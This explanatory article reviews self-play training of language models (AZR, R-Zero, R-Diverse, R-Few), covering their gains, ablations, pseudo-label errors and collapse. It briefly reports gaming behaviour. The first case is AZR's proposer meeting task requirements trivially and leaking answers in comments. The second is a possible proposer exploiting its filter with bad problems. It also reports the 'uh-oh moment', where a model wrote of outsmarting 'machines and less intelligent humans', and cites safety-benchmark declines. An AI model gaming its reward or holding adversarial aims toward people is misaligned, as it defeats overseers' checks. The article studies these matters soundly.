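| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 3.6 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 3.2 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 42.1 | 50.1 | 2.8 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

The mathematics scores are surprising because the models practised only on code. The two 7B Qwen models' average mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points, while other researchers' models that had trained on collections of coding problems gained only 0.65 points on average. Some of the tests are very small, and two-fifths of the 15.2-point gain comes from three school competitions on which the model solved 13 more of the 100 problems. But its scores on the three other mathematics tests rose by 16 to 19 points, so luck can't explain the result.

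The Coder models gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the method works better on larger models. The evidence is weaker than these totals suggest. The 14B Coder model gained less in coding than the 7B one, and its larger gain in mathematics started from a lower score. The larger of the two plain Qwen models gained 8.0 points overall, only slightly more than the smaller one's 7.0. All of these were small models of 2025, and the experiment doesn't show how the method would work on a model many times larger.

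The paper's headline comparison is between AZR and models trained on human-curated examples. AZR's best 7B model scored 50.4, and the best of the others, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.6. But AZR's model started from the Coder model, while Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B and trained on 57,000 mathematics and science problems. When AZR started from the same plain model, it scored only 46.8. Among the models that started from the Coder model, AZR's best rival trained on 22,000 coding examples and scored 44.3. In mathematics alone, three of the four models trained on mathematics problems beat both of AZR's 7B models. So self-made tasks could compete with human-curated ones at this size, but the paper doesn't show that they are better.

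### Where the gains came from

The proposer's reward is the most distinctive part of AZR, but it accounts for little of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues retrained the plain 7B model with parts of the system removed.

| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 43.3 |
| Deduction and abduction only | 43.8 |
| No earlier programs shown to the proposer | 43.8 |
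| Proposer prompted but not rewarded | 45.4 |
| Full AZR | 46.8 |

The model gained 5.6 of the 7 points even when the proposer only followed its instructions and got no reward for choosing tasks well. Showing the proposer earlier programs, so that it could write something different, contributed about twice as much as rewarding it. Training on deduction tasks alone produced half of the total gain.

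Another explanation for the gains is that Qwen models improve at mathematics under almost any training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen's gains from random rewards to test problems in its pre-training data. On freshly generated calculations that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced steady gains. According to the review, the cause is still unsettled.

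These experiments used Qwen2.5-Math, which is related to the models used in AZR, and none of them ran AZR with random rewards. Still, AZR improved Llama much less than it improved a Qwen model of similar size. Alibaba's own post-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, which used about a million demonstrations and 150,000 reinforcement learning examples, scored 46.7, almost the same as the plain model after AZR training. AZR may therefore have brought out much the same ability that ordinary post-training does. That would save human work, but it wouldn't mean going beyond what human data can teach.

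Memorised test problems can't fully explain the gains either. The 2025 AIME took place after Qwen2.5 was released, and AZR raised the 14B Coder model's score on it from zero to six of the 30 problems.

### How much human input "zero data" leaves out

Zhao and colleagues use "zero data" to mean training without outside questions, answers or demonstrations. The term is accurate in that sense, and it distinguishes AZR from DeepSeek's R1, which learned from answer keys. But it is misleading as a description of the whole system, because people supplied almost everything around the training loop.

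| Supplied by people | In AZR | How much it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Qwen or Llama, trained on vast amounts of text and code, much of it by people | Gains ranged from 3.2 points for Llama to 13.2 for the largest Coder model |
| Python interpreter | Computes the right answers and checks the solver's | The loop has no verifier without it |
| Task types | Deduction, abduction and induction | Using only deduction cost 3.5 points |
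| Prompts | Instructions for proposing and solving each type of task | The paper tests no other wording |
| Filters | Checks for crashes, random behaviour and 15 forbidden modules | The paper doesn't test them separately |
| Seed program | A function that returns its input | Starting from human-written coding problems led to about the same coding score |

The pretrained model is by far people's largest contribution. AlphaZero, to which Zhao and colleagues compare AZR, started from random moves, whereas AZR starts from a model that has already learned to write working programs from code that programmers wrote. The 7B Coder model began 3.6 points behind the plain 7B model in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead, so the extra code in its earlier training seems to have helped it learn more from the loop.

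The prompts also steer the choice of tasks more than "self-proposed" suggests. They call for programs that need many steps of reasoning and recommend techniques such as trees, graphs and dynamic programming (solving a problem by combining the answers to smaller ones). The model picks each puzzle after people have chosen the subject and described what a good puzzle looks like.

The seed program, on the other hand, matters little, and Zhao and colleagues think the model could have started without it. When they replaced the starter examples the model had written itself with problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding interviews, the coding scores were higher at first but levelled off at about the same point. The mathematics scores ended up lower.

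The model never trained on the human-written benchmarks, but its designers used them to decide how to train it. Zhao and colleagues tried a fourth task type, predicting which error a faulty program would raise, and dropped it because it didn't change benchmark results. They also had the proposer build new programs out of old ones, hoping the tasks would get progressively harder. The model often wrote a program that just called the old one and returned its result, which met the requirement but added no difficulty. Other programs gave away part of the answer in comments or stored values. Removing these leaks lowered performance, so the researchers left them in. They suspect that comments work as hints that make some otherwise impossible tasks solvable.

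### Falling variety and the limits of the starting model

AZR's loop has no built-in end. In the published runs, the 3B model levelled off on tasks like those it practised, while the 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 steps. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (October 2025), Chae, Alam and Rastogi looked for signs of what might stop the loop. They ran the AZR code on the 3B and 7B Coder models and tracked entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a model's next word is. Entropy fell during training in both models, meaning their outputs became less varied. It stayed higher in the proposer role than in the solver role, and it fell more slowly when the researchers stopped training the proposer.

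They also tested whether the models had learned to solve new problems or had become more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes. They gave each model many attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better than the originals with few attempts. With many attempts, the originals did as well or better, although their lead was not statistically significant. This suggests that AZR mainly makes good answers more frequent. That still helps someone who asks a question once, but it would limit how much the loop can improve a model.

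Chae and colleagues back this up with a proof. If the original model gives zero probability to every correct answer to a problem, the solver never produces one, so Python never rewards one and training can't make one more likely. But language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero. A second version covers very improbable answers, but it only limits how much their probability can grow in a single update, and small increases can add up over hundreds of updates. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the proof, though they come from two small models.

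The proposer did make the tasks harder as training went on. Chae and colleagues tested 800 deduction tasks from different stages and found a lower solve rate on the later ones. They also tried a reward that peaks at a solve rate of 50%, so that two successes in eight earn the same 0.5 as six. Accuracy was 2% lower than with the original rule. The usual argument for aiming at 50% is based on methods like GRPO, so it may not apply to AZR. Chae and colleagues conclude that the proposer is the critical component. This fits the earlier experiments only if it means that the system needs a source of varied tasks, since training the proposer to provide them added just 1.4 points.

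Whether the tasks stay varied is less clear. Zhao and colleagues found that the programs became more complex and differed more from the examples in the prompt. But Liu, Qi and colleagues reran the code on a 3B model (*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, 2026) and report that the proposer fell back on a few patterns and the solver got worse. By the ninth round, the solver's average reward on abduction tasks was 0.94 out of 1, so nearly all of them had become easy, which the proposer's reward is supposed to prevent.

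### The "uh-oh moment"

While training the Llama model, Zhao and colleagues saw several worrying pieces of reasoning. In the example they print, from step 132, the model planned a new task with an absurdly convoluted function and wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such a training loop needs oversight even if nobody has to write its tasks.

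The remark is less alarming in context. The prompt had asked for a difficult puzzle to give to a "test subject" as an "I.Q. test", and a plan to outsmart the reader is an exaggerated version of that request. The paper doesn't report that the model then did anything harmful. Broader tests give more reason for concern. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that the released 7B and 14B AZR models did worse on safety benchmarks than the models they started from.

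## R-Zero: self-made questions marked by majority vote, and why the gains reverse

AZR can check its answers because all its tasks are programs. Most questions have no program that computes the answer, and *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, August 2025, later published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026) describes a self-improvement loop that doesn't need one. One model writes mathematics problems and another solves them, and the loop treats the solver's most common answer to each problem as correct. Scores rose for up to three rounds and then fell, and several other groups have since repeated the experiment to find out why.

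### One round of R-Zero

The proposer and the solver start as two copies of the same pretrained model. Each round has three stages.

1. Train the proposer. Its instructions ask for competition problems from any field of mathematics, hard enough that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve them. The solver, which doesn't change during this stage, answers each problem ten times. GRPO then rewards the proposer for problems on which the solver's answers are divided.
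2. Build the practice set. The updated proposer writes 8,000 problems and the solver again answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. A program keeps the problem only if between three and seven of the ten answers match it.
3. Train the solver. An answer that matches the pseudo-label gets a reward of 1, and any other answer gets 0.

The proposer's reward for difficulty is

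r = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|,

where p is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one. The reward is 1 if five answers agree and 0 if all ten do. If six agree, p is 0.6 and the reward is 0.8. Huang and colleagues justify the peak at one half with a result from earlier research: the distance between the solver and the best possible solver is at least proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest there. That result is about the reward the solver trains on, which in R-Zero measures agreement. The proposer therefore learns to write problems that will change the solver a lot, whether or not the change is an improvement.

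A repetition penalty is meant to keep the problems varied. A program groups the problems in each batch by BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences from machine translation. Each problem's reward is then reduced by its group's fraction of the batch. If 16 of 128 problems have similar wording, each loses 0.125, so one with six agreeing answers gets 0.675 instead of 0.8. The reward can't go below zero.

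Removing the repetition penalty lowered a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average mathematics score by 3.3 points, and removing the three-to-seven filter lowered it by 1.7 points. The filter removes easy problems and probably some badly written ones, since answers to an unclear question tend to vary.

### When the majority is wrong

Suppose the proposer sets the earlier sum, 478 + 356. Six of the solver's ten answers are 724, the result without the carries, and the other four are 834, the correct answer. The proposer gets a reward of 0.8, the same as if the six had been right, and the sum passes the filter with 724 as its pseudo-label.

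R-Zero then trains the solver on five new attempts at each problem. If three of them end in 724, the wrong answer, and two in 834, the right one, GRPO gives each wrong answer a score of +0.82 and each right one −1.22, so the mistake becomes more common. Later, the solver may answer 724 nine times out of ten. The proposer would then earn only 0.2 for the sum, and the filter would discard it as too easy. The loop can no longer correct the mistake, because R-Zero cannot distinguish a sum that the solver has mastered from one that it always gets wrong.

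### The rise and fall

Huang and colleagues ran four rounds with Qwen3 models of three sizes. The scores below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks. The last column gives the share of the 4B model's pseudo-labels that matched answers from Google's Gemini.

| Rounds | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Correct pseudo-labels (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.77 | 32.71 | 42.58 | |
| 1 | 27.39 | 39.19 | 48.06 | 71.0% |
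| 2 | 27.15 | 39.20 | 48.44 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 25.05 | 37.03 | 49.07 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 25.15 | 38.27 | 46.52 | 42.2% |

The 4B model gained 6.49 points in three rounds, 5.48 of them in the first, and lost 2.55 in the fourth. An 8B model, which is not in the table, rose from 49.18 to 54.69 in three rounds. Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models go more rounds before their scores fall. The evidence for this is thin, since the 1.7B model's peak score, in round two, was only 0.01 points higher than its score in round one.

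Training the proposer mattered more than it did in AZR. After one round, the 4B solver scored 3.7 points higher with a trained proposer than with an untrained one, and the 8B solver 1.5 points higher. The gains also depended on the starting model. Two models that other researchers built from Llama 3.1 gained only 2.7 and 2.1 points. Qwen models have improved under almost any reward in other experiments, so part of R-Zero's first-round gain may have little to do with the quality of its problems.

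Other groups also found a reversal, but at different times. When Li, He and colleagues (2026) reran R-Zero for *R-Diverse*, the 4B model peaked after round three and fell to 42.9 by round five, almost back where it started. *J-Zero* (2026) reports a peak at round two. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds, and accuracy was highest in round nine. The timing evidently depends on the training setup, so a developer can't rely on stopping after round three to get the best model.

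The decision to stop is therefore an important human contribution to a system that its designers call fully autonomous. R-Zero needs no outside problems, answer keys or Python interpreter, but the 4B model's headline score of 49.07 is the best of four checkpoints, and someone had to pick it using benchmarks that people wrote. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) instead reports whatever score the model had after five rounds. On its six benchmarks, an 8B model scored 39.4 after those rounds, against 38.9 without them. The one difference from R-Zero's loop was that the solver trained on the answer the proposer wrote with each problem instead of the majority answer. People's choice of subject seems to have mattered less. When Huang and colleagues removed mathematics from the proposer's instructions, so that it also wrote logic and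 common-sense questions, the results barely changed.

### Wrong labels

The majority vote is the obvious possible cause of the reversal. Huang and colleagues took 200 problems from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The share of majority-vote answers that matched GPT-4o's fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. The problems also got harder. The round-one solver answered 59% of round-one problems correctly, but only 47% of round-three problems.

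Gemini's figures are much lower than GPT-4o's, by 14 points in round three, so the true error rate is uncertain, but both sets of figures fall steeply. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) compared the pseudo-labels of a similar loop with answers that people had verified, and found that accuracy fell from 83% to 65% over five rounds. The vote can be even less reliable in other subjects. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) describes a loop for questions about videos that gets the right answers by running code. A majority vote would have mislabelled 52.5% of 7,420 training questions.

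Huang and colleagues nevertheless doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the reversal. They point out that the 0.6B model began to decline when 71% of its labels were still right, while the 4B model kept improving until only 49% were. Those percentages come from the last round before each decline. In the rounds where scores fell, 53% of labels were right for the 0.6B model, 52% for the 1.7B and 42% for the 4B. These figures are close enough that larger models might simply tolerate somewhat more errors.

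*Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports a more direct test, which deliberately added errors to a running self-play loop. Performance on tasks like those in training collapsed at 40% noise, and the average over all tests collapsed at 70%. Training on a fixed set of tasks is less fragile, and in earlier work a verifier with 15% noise gave nearly the same benefit as a perfect one. In a loop, wrong labels also affect which tasks the proposer learns to write, and those tasks lead to further errors. By round three, 37% to 51% of R-Zero's labels were wrong, depending on who marked them. Its errors may also do more harm than random ones, because the solver repeats the same mistakes and the vote rewards them each time.

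But wrong labels can't be the only cause of the decline, because loops can also decline when the labels are right. Wang and colleagues trained a 4B model for 15 rounds in a simplified loop of their own, which checked answers against the true ones. The model's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 43.0% in round four and fell to 28.9% by the end. AZR also declined when they reran it, from 48.3% to 41.6%, but that result is harder to interpret because they gave every method the same verifier, which may not have been Python.

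### Different wording, same skill

Suppose one problem is to find the number of rabbits on a farm where the chickens and rabbits have 35 heads and 94 legs in total. Another is to find the number of cars in a group of 35 motorcycles and cars with 94 wheels. Both problems lead to the same two equations and the same answer, 12, but because their wording differs, their BLEU similarity would be low and R-Zero's repetition penalty would hardly apply. The penalty also would not catch an exact copy of a problem from an earlier round, because it compares only problems in the same batch.

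Li and colleagues found that R-Zero's proposer increasingly repeated itself in both ways, even as its repetition penalty fell. They had GPT-4o compare new problems with the most similar earlier ones, and the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. The absolute figures mean little, because GPT-4o was told to count any two problems that use the same core technique as duplicates, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. Some increase is also expected as the collection of earlier problems grows. But the collection also grew in R-Diverse, Li and colleagues' modified version of R-Zero, and its share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%.

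R-Diverse compares problems by how one would solve them. A coding model translates each problem into a short Python function with neutral names, so that chickens and motorcycles both become x. Another model turns the function into a list of numbers, and a program measures how similar two lists are, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. The proposer then pays a penalty for resembling any problem from earlier rounds:

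P = 0.5 · max(0, S_max − 0.5) + 0.5 · max(0, S_mean − 0.25).

S_max is the similarity to the closest earlier problem, and S_mean is the average similarity to all of them. If these are 0.9 and 0.35, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. This is a large deduction because R-Diverse's reward for difficulty is at most 0.5, half of R-Zero's maximum. A problem with six agreeing answers would get 0.4 for difficulty, and the penalty would reduce that to 0.15, before a further deduction for repetition within the batch. R-Diverse also takes 30% of the solver's practice problems from earlier rounds so that the solver doesn't forget them.

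The 4B model's mathematics average rose in every round, from 42.58 at the start to 48.98, 50.07, 50.68, 51.63 and finally 52.59. The final score was 3.5 points above R-Zero's peak. It was 49.62 without the penalty and practice based on earlier rounds, and 50.50 when R-Diverse compared wording instead of methods of solution. Both features therefore helped, but using earlier rounds helped more than comparing methods.

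Dineen and colleagues used a simpler way to keep the proposer from repeating itself. Their method, vocabulary dropout, blocks a random 15% or 25% of the tokens in the proposer's vocabulary and changes the selection with every batch, so a phrase that earned a high reward in one batch may be impossible to write in the next. After five rounds, the 8B solver scored 43.8 with 25% of tokens blocked, compared with 39.4 without blocking. The 4B solver's score rose from 38.3 to 39.3 with 15% blocked but fell to 36.5 with 25%, perhaps because a small model has fewer other ways to express the same thing.

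Without dropout, the proposer was already writing repetitive problems by round two. For the 8B pair, average agreement among the solver's answers to new problems rose from 71% to 92%, so most of the problems were too easy to pass the filter. In the final round, only 6.4% of the proposer's problems passed, compared with 17.6% with dropout. Huang and colleagues found that the problems became harder, but they tested only those that had passed the filter, while Dineen and colleagues measured everything the proposer wrote.

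This experiment also helps to separate the effect of variety from the effect of correct labels. In the final round, GPT-4.1 mini confirmed the answers to 163 of the 8B pair's 510 usable problems without dropout, and to 325 of 1,408 with it. Dropout doubled the number of confirmed answers but tripled the number of unconfirmed ones, yet the solver did better with it.

Dineen and colleagues then removed as many label errors as they could by keeping only the problems on which GPT-5 mini reached the same answer. They trained a fresh 4B model on each set, and it scored 41.3 with the dropout problems and 38.2 with the ordinary ones. Since both sets had checked answers, the difference must come from the problems themselves, though it is modest and nearly half of it comes from a single small set of contest problems. The same model scored 30.1 before training, so even the repetitive ordinary problems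 could teach a model that hadn't already trained on similar ones, as long as the answers were right.

### When new data stop adding information

That result fits an explanation from Liu and colleagues, who reran AZR's code and saw its proposer fall back on a few patterns. They argue that a loop keeps improving only if each round contains more information that the model can still learn. A model can learn almost nothing more from a hundred copies of an easy sum, or from a page of random digits, although the digits are impossible to predict. It needs structure that it can discover given its size and computing time. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the estimated amount of such structure fluctuated during self-play instead of rising.

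Wang and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, which they call learnable information gain. After each round, they train a very small language model, with 160 million parameters, on that round's problems and solutions. They then measure how well it predicts the text of the next round. The gain in round t is

C_t = L(D_t) − L(D_{t−1}),

where D_t is the text from round t and L is the small model's average surprise per token, −log P. Suppose the small model's surprise is 1.2 on the round it trained on and 1.5 on the new one. The gain is then 0.3, so the new round contains patterns that the old one lacked. If the surprise on the new round were also 1.2, the gain would be zero.

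If the small model matched the earlier round perfectly, the gain would equal

C_t = KL(p_t ‖ p_{t−1}) + H(p_t) − H(p_{t−1}).

The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution of texts, p_t, has moved from the old one, and the entropy H measures how varied each distribution is. The result can therefore be zero even when the problems have changed, because a move to a new topic and a loss of variety can cancel out.

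In the stripped-down loop, the gain reached zero in round three and accuracy peaked in round four. Wang and colleagues' figures show that accuracy had already dropped from 43.0% to 38.3% by round eight. The measure therefore gave less warning than the six rounds they report, which they count by dating the start of the decline to round nine of 15. Across six methods, including R-Zero, AZR and R-Diverse, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

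The measure works well as a signal to stop. Stopping each of the six loops after two rounds below the threshold gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after all 15 rounds. Using the score on a held-out test to decide when to stop did slightly better, at 47.0%, but the new measure needs no test with known answers, which matters most in subjects where such tests are scarce.

It is weaker as an explanation. C_t measures novelty, and a batch of nonsense would score high because the small model couldn't predict it. Wang and colleagues also prove that a closed loop can't gain information about the ability it is meant to learn. If X is that ability and P_t is the model after round t, then I(P_{t+1}; X) ≤ I(P_t; X), where I measures how much one reveals about the other. The proof applies to every round, yet R-Zero's 4B model gained more than five points in its first, so a model can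 evidently get better at using information it already has. The theorem sets a limit on this improvement, but it doesn't show how far away the limit is or why accuracy falls instead of levelling off.

### Model collapse

The fall resembles model collapse, the deterioration that can occur when models train repeatedly on model-generated text or images. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes the result as increasingly uniform and meaningless output. Sampling alone is enough to start the process. If 1% of a model's solutions use an unusual method, a sample of 100 will miss it 37% of the time, and a new model that learns only from that sample may lose the method. Rare methods tend to disappear first, and the training loop has no way to restore them.

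Huang and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in R-Zero, and the loop with true answers shows the same narrowing. Wang and colleagues had the model attempt 500 problems eight times each. Between rounds 4 and 15, the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. The share of problems it solved at least once fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, so the solver was losing solutions it could find earlier.

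Unlike the usual experiments on model collapse, R-Zero filters its data and rewards only some of the answers. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this kind of filtering for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, and shows that a verifier can turn deterioration into improvement, depending on how biased and how selective it is. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) reports that checked synthetic data have outperformed unchecked data in experiments, and in some settings even a full set of human-written data. But R-Zero's verifier is the solver's own vote, so it has the same biases as the solver.

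Adding real data is the other common remedy, but theoretical results conflict on whether it works. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites proofs that training stays stable if the share of real data is large enough, but also a result that collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed. For language models, the question has to be settled by experiments such as R-Few, which adds a small number of human examples to a loop like R-Zero.

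### Postponing the plateau and removing it

| Remedy | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models for proposer and solver | Peak after round 1 | Peak after round 3, then a fall |
| R-Diverse | Peak after round 3 | Still rising when training ended after round 5 |
| Vocabulary dropout, 8B | 39.4 after round 5 | 43.8 after round 5 |
| Practice aimed at diagnosed errors (*Learning What to Practice*) | Peak of 69.5% in round 3 | Peak of 72.3% in round 5, then a fall to 71.4% by round 7 |

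Two of these remedies clearly postponed the decline but did not prevent it. Diagnosing errors delayed it by two rounds. When Huang and colleagues used a single model for both roles, its score fell from the second round on, and its pseudo-labels were less accurate in every round. They suggest that a model is overconfident about problems it has written itself.

R-Diverse's gains also reversed when Wang and colleagues reran it for 15 rounds, although it had seemed to prevent this in the five rounds that Li and colleagues ran. In the longer run, its accuracy peaked at 49.9% in round eight and fell to 45.5% by the end. The peak was about one point higher than R-Zero's but came a round earlier, so more varied problems didn't postpone the decline in that experiment. Dineen and colleagues stopped after five rounds, so their results can't show whether vocabulary dropout would keep working in a longer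 run.

Changing which tasks enter training may be more promising than changing the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, a strict filter prevented collapse with every reward tested, and no reward prevented it without the filter. R-Zero's filter selects for disagreement among the solver's answers, which a badly written problem can cause as well as a hard one can. A proposer may even learn to exploit this by writing bad problems. To remove them, the filter would need a way to check that a problem makes sense and that its answer is right, but R-Zero was designed to work without such a check.

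None of these experiments has shown that a remedy removes the plateau. *J-Zero*, which also trains the judge, comes closest. It was still improving when its training budget ran out after ten rounds. Wang and colleagues ended the closed loop when their measure approached zero, then trained on problems from public mathematics collections. The model still wrote and marked its own answers, but the new problems raised the 4B model's mathematics average further, from 53.55 to 55.67.

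## R-Few: what a small amount of human data adds

Wang and colleagues' closed loop began to improve again once they gave it problems from public collections. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (December 2025), Yu, Liang and colleagues add human material from the start. Their system, R-Few, is a modified version of R-Zero, which some of them had also worked on. They trained two models with 1% and 5% of a set of about 232,000 questions and answers, and compared them with models trained on none of the set and on all of it. The comparison gives a rough estimate of how much human examples help such a loop.

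### Two changes to the loop

R-Zero's proposer writes problems from its instructions alone. R-Few's proposer is also given between zero and five human questions, drawn at random each time. One question in the set is how much work it takes to push a 1 kg box one metre along a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.5. Given this example, the proposer might write another friction problem or something unrelated, since the instructions allow any school or university subject and encourage going beyond the examples. With zero examples, it works much as R-Zero's proposer does.

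The proposer's reward is still highest when the solver's answers split evenly, with a deduction for repetition. Yu and colleagues also describe a bonus for resembling the human questions, but their reward formula leaves it out, so it is unclear whether they used it. They first gave the proposer a short warm-up on the required format, because the base model sometimes ignored instructions when the prompt got longer.

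The other change is that the solver trains on human questions as well as self-made ones. It attempts each question several times, and R-Few keeps the questions with a solve rate between 0.3 and 0.7. With eight attempts, that means three, four or five correct. Human questions come with an answer, while self-made questions still get theirs from a majority vote. Because human questions are scarce, correct answers to them get extra weight in the reward. Training alternates between five steps for the proposer and ten for the solver, until the solver has trained for 100 steps.

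### The gain per thousand examples

Yu and colleagues tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks and four general ones. The scores are averages over all nine. The model trained on the whole set was General-Reasoner, from the paper of the same name by Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025). They trained it by reinforcement learning, without any self-made questions.

| Training | Human examples | 4B model | 8B model |
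|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | about 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The early examples seem to help far more than the later ones. Compared with R-Zero, the first 2,300 added 1.7 points for the 4B model and 1.4 for the 8B model, or about 0.73 and 0.60 points per thousand examples. The next 9,300 added 0.8 and 1.6 points, or 0.09 and 0.17 per thousand. General-Reasoner gained only 0.05 and 0.03 points per thousand over the untrained model.

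Yu and colleagues don't report how much their scores vary between runs, so these figures are less precise than they look. *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026) reports a spread of about 0.4 to 0.7 points for two similar methods on a 4B model. The 0.8-point difference between 1% and 5% on the 4B model could therefore be mostly chance. Results also differ between laboratories. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran R-Zero on the same 4B model, and it averaged 46.6 on these nine tests, 1.6 points lower than in Yu and colleagues' run. This difference is almost as large as the gain from the first 2,300 examples.

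A gain per thousand examples also suggests that each example teaches the model something separate, which may be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on a single example can match training on thousands, and concludes that the reasoning ability was already in the base model. If so, a few examples may be enough to bring it out, and more examples would add little, however good they were.

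### How much of the gain came from human examples

R-Few differs from R-Zero in more than its human examples. Using the 8B model with 5% human data, Yu and colleagues removed three other parts of the system, one at a time.

| Version | Mathematics | General | All nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full R-Few | 71.0 | 38.9 | 56.7 |
| No selection by difficulty | 69.1 | 38.1 | 55.3 |
| No warm-up for the proposer | 69.1 | 37.9 | 55.2 |
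| Proposer not trained | 68.0 | 37.4 | 54.4 |

(In their text, Yu and colleagues give smaller losses for the untrained proposer, 1.9 and 1.0 points, but those numbers match the warm-up row.)

Selecting questions by difficulty added 1.4 points, the same amount the first 2,300 human examples appear to add at this size. R-Zero also filters questions by difficulty, so the whole 1.4 points shouldn't be subtracted from R-Few's lead. But no experiment removed only the human examples, so the true gain per thousand human examples could be well below 0.60 points.

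*TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) isolates the value of the answers more cleanly, because it starts with a collection of questions and varies how many have answer keys. A 7B mathematics model trained on 1,000 questions with keys averaged 39.4%, while the best method without keys reached 38.3% using 45,000 questions. Adding 3,000 questions without keys to the 1,000 raised the score by only 0.6 points when the researchers simply mixed the two kinds, but by 3.2 points when they used only the added questions whose solve rate changed over time in the same way as that of the questions with keys. With this selection, 4,000 questions with keys and 12,000 without beat 45,000 with keys. A small number of trusted answers therefore helped a lot, partly because they helped to identify which of the model's own answers to trust.

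### Why the two model sizes support different conclusions

At 4B, General-Reasoner, with the full human set, was still clearly better. R-Few with 5% closed only 2.5 points of the 6.1-point gap between R-Zero and General-Reasoner, which left it 3.6 points behind. At 8B, R-Few with 5% scored 0.7 points higher than General-Reasoner. These results suggest that a loop with a few examples can replace a large human data set for the larger model but not for the smaller one. Yu and colleagues think that larger models understand the human examples better and write better questions from them.

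The 8B result is the weaker of the two. R-Few's lead comes from AMC, a school mathematics competition on which it scored 72.3 and General-Reasoner scored 64.8. Without AMC, R-Few averages 54.8 and General-Reasoner 54.9. AMC scores in the other papers move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests the test has 40 questions. The gap is then about three questions. R-Zero's AMC score at 8B varied by almost as much between laboratories: Yu and colleagues got 62.8, and Liu and colleagues got 70.0. On MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two large tests covering many subjects, General-Reasoner was ahead by nearly two points.

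The 8B score for General-Reasoner may also be too low. Its 4B scores match those published by Ma and colleagues, but they trained 4B, 7B and 14B models and no 8B model. Yu and colleagues don't explain where the 8B figure comes from. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) reports results for the same 8B base model after training on about 61,000 questions from the set. The trained model scored 65.9 or 67.2 on MMLU-Pro, depending on the method, compared with 63.2 for R-Few. The untrained model also scored 1.8 points higher in that paper, so part of the gap comes from differences in testing. At 8B, it is fairer to describe R-Few as "about level" with General-Reasoner than "ahead".

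There is some independent evidence that larger models need fewer outside labels. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, trained models on puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. A 4B model reached 44.8% when it judged its own answers and 53.3% with answer keys. A 12B model reached 52.8% and 53.6% under the same two conditions. But it is odd that, with answer keys, the larger model scored barely higher than the smaller one. If something else in the training held the larger model back, its small gap is weak evidence that it needs fewer labels.

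One study used two Qwen models and another used two Gemma models, all far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Human data may become less necessary as models grow, but results from four small models aren't enough to establish that.

### Keeping the questions on track

Human examples also seem to prevent some of the drift in R-Zero's questions. Yu and colleagues measured the variety of neighbouring word pairs in the questions. In R-Zero, this measure fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, then rose as the questions became extremely long. Longer questions contain more distinct word pairs, so the rise probably doesn't mean the questions became more varied. In R-Few, both variety and length stayed stable.

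The questions became harder in both systems, judging by how often the untrained 8B model got them wrong. Yu and colleagues think R-Zero's questions got harder mainly because they got longer, and R-Few's because they required deeper reasoning. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. Counting word pairs also misses reworded problems, as R-Zero's repetition penalty does. Yu and colleagues don't report how often the majority vote was right, so the experiment can't show whether human examples reduced the number of wrong labels.

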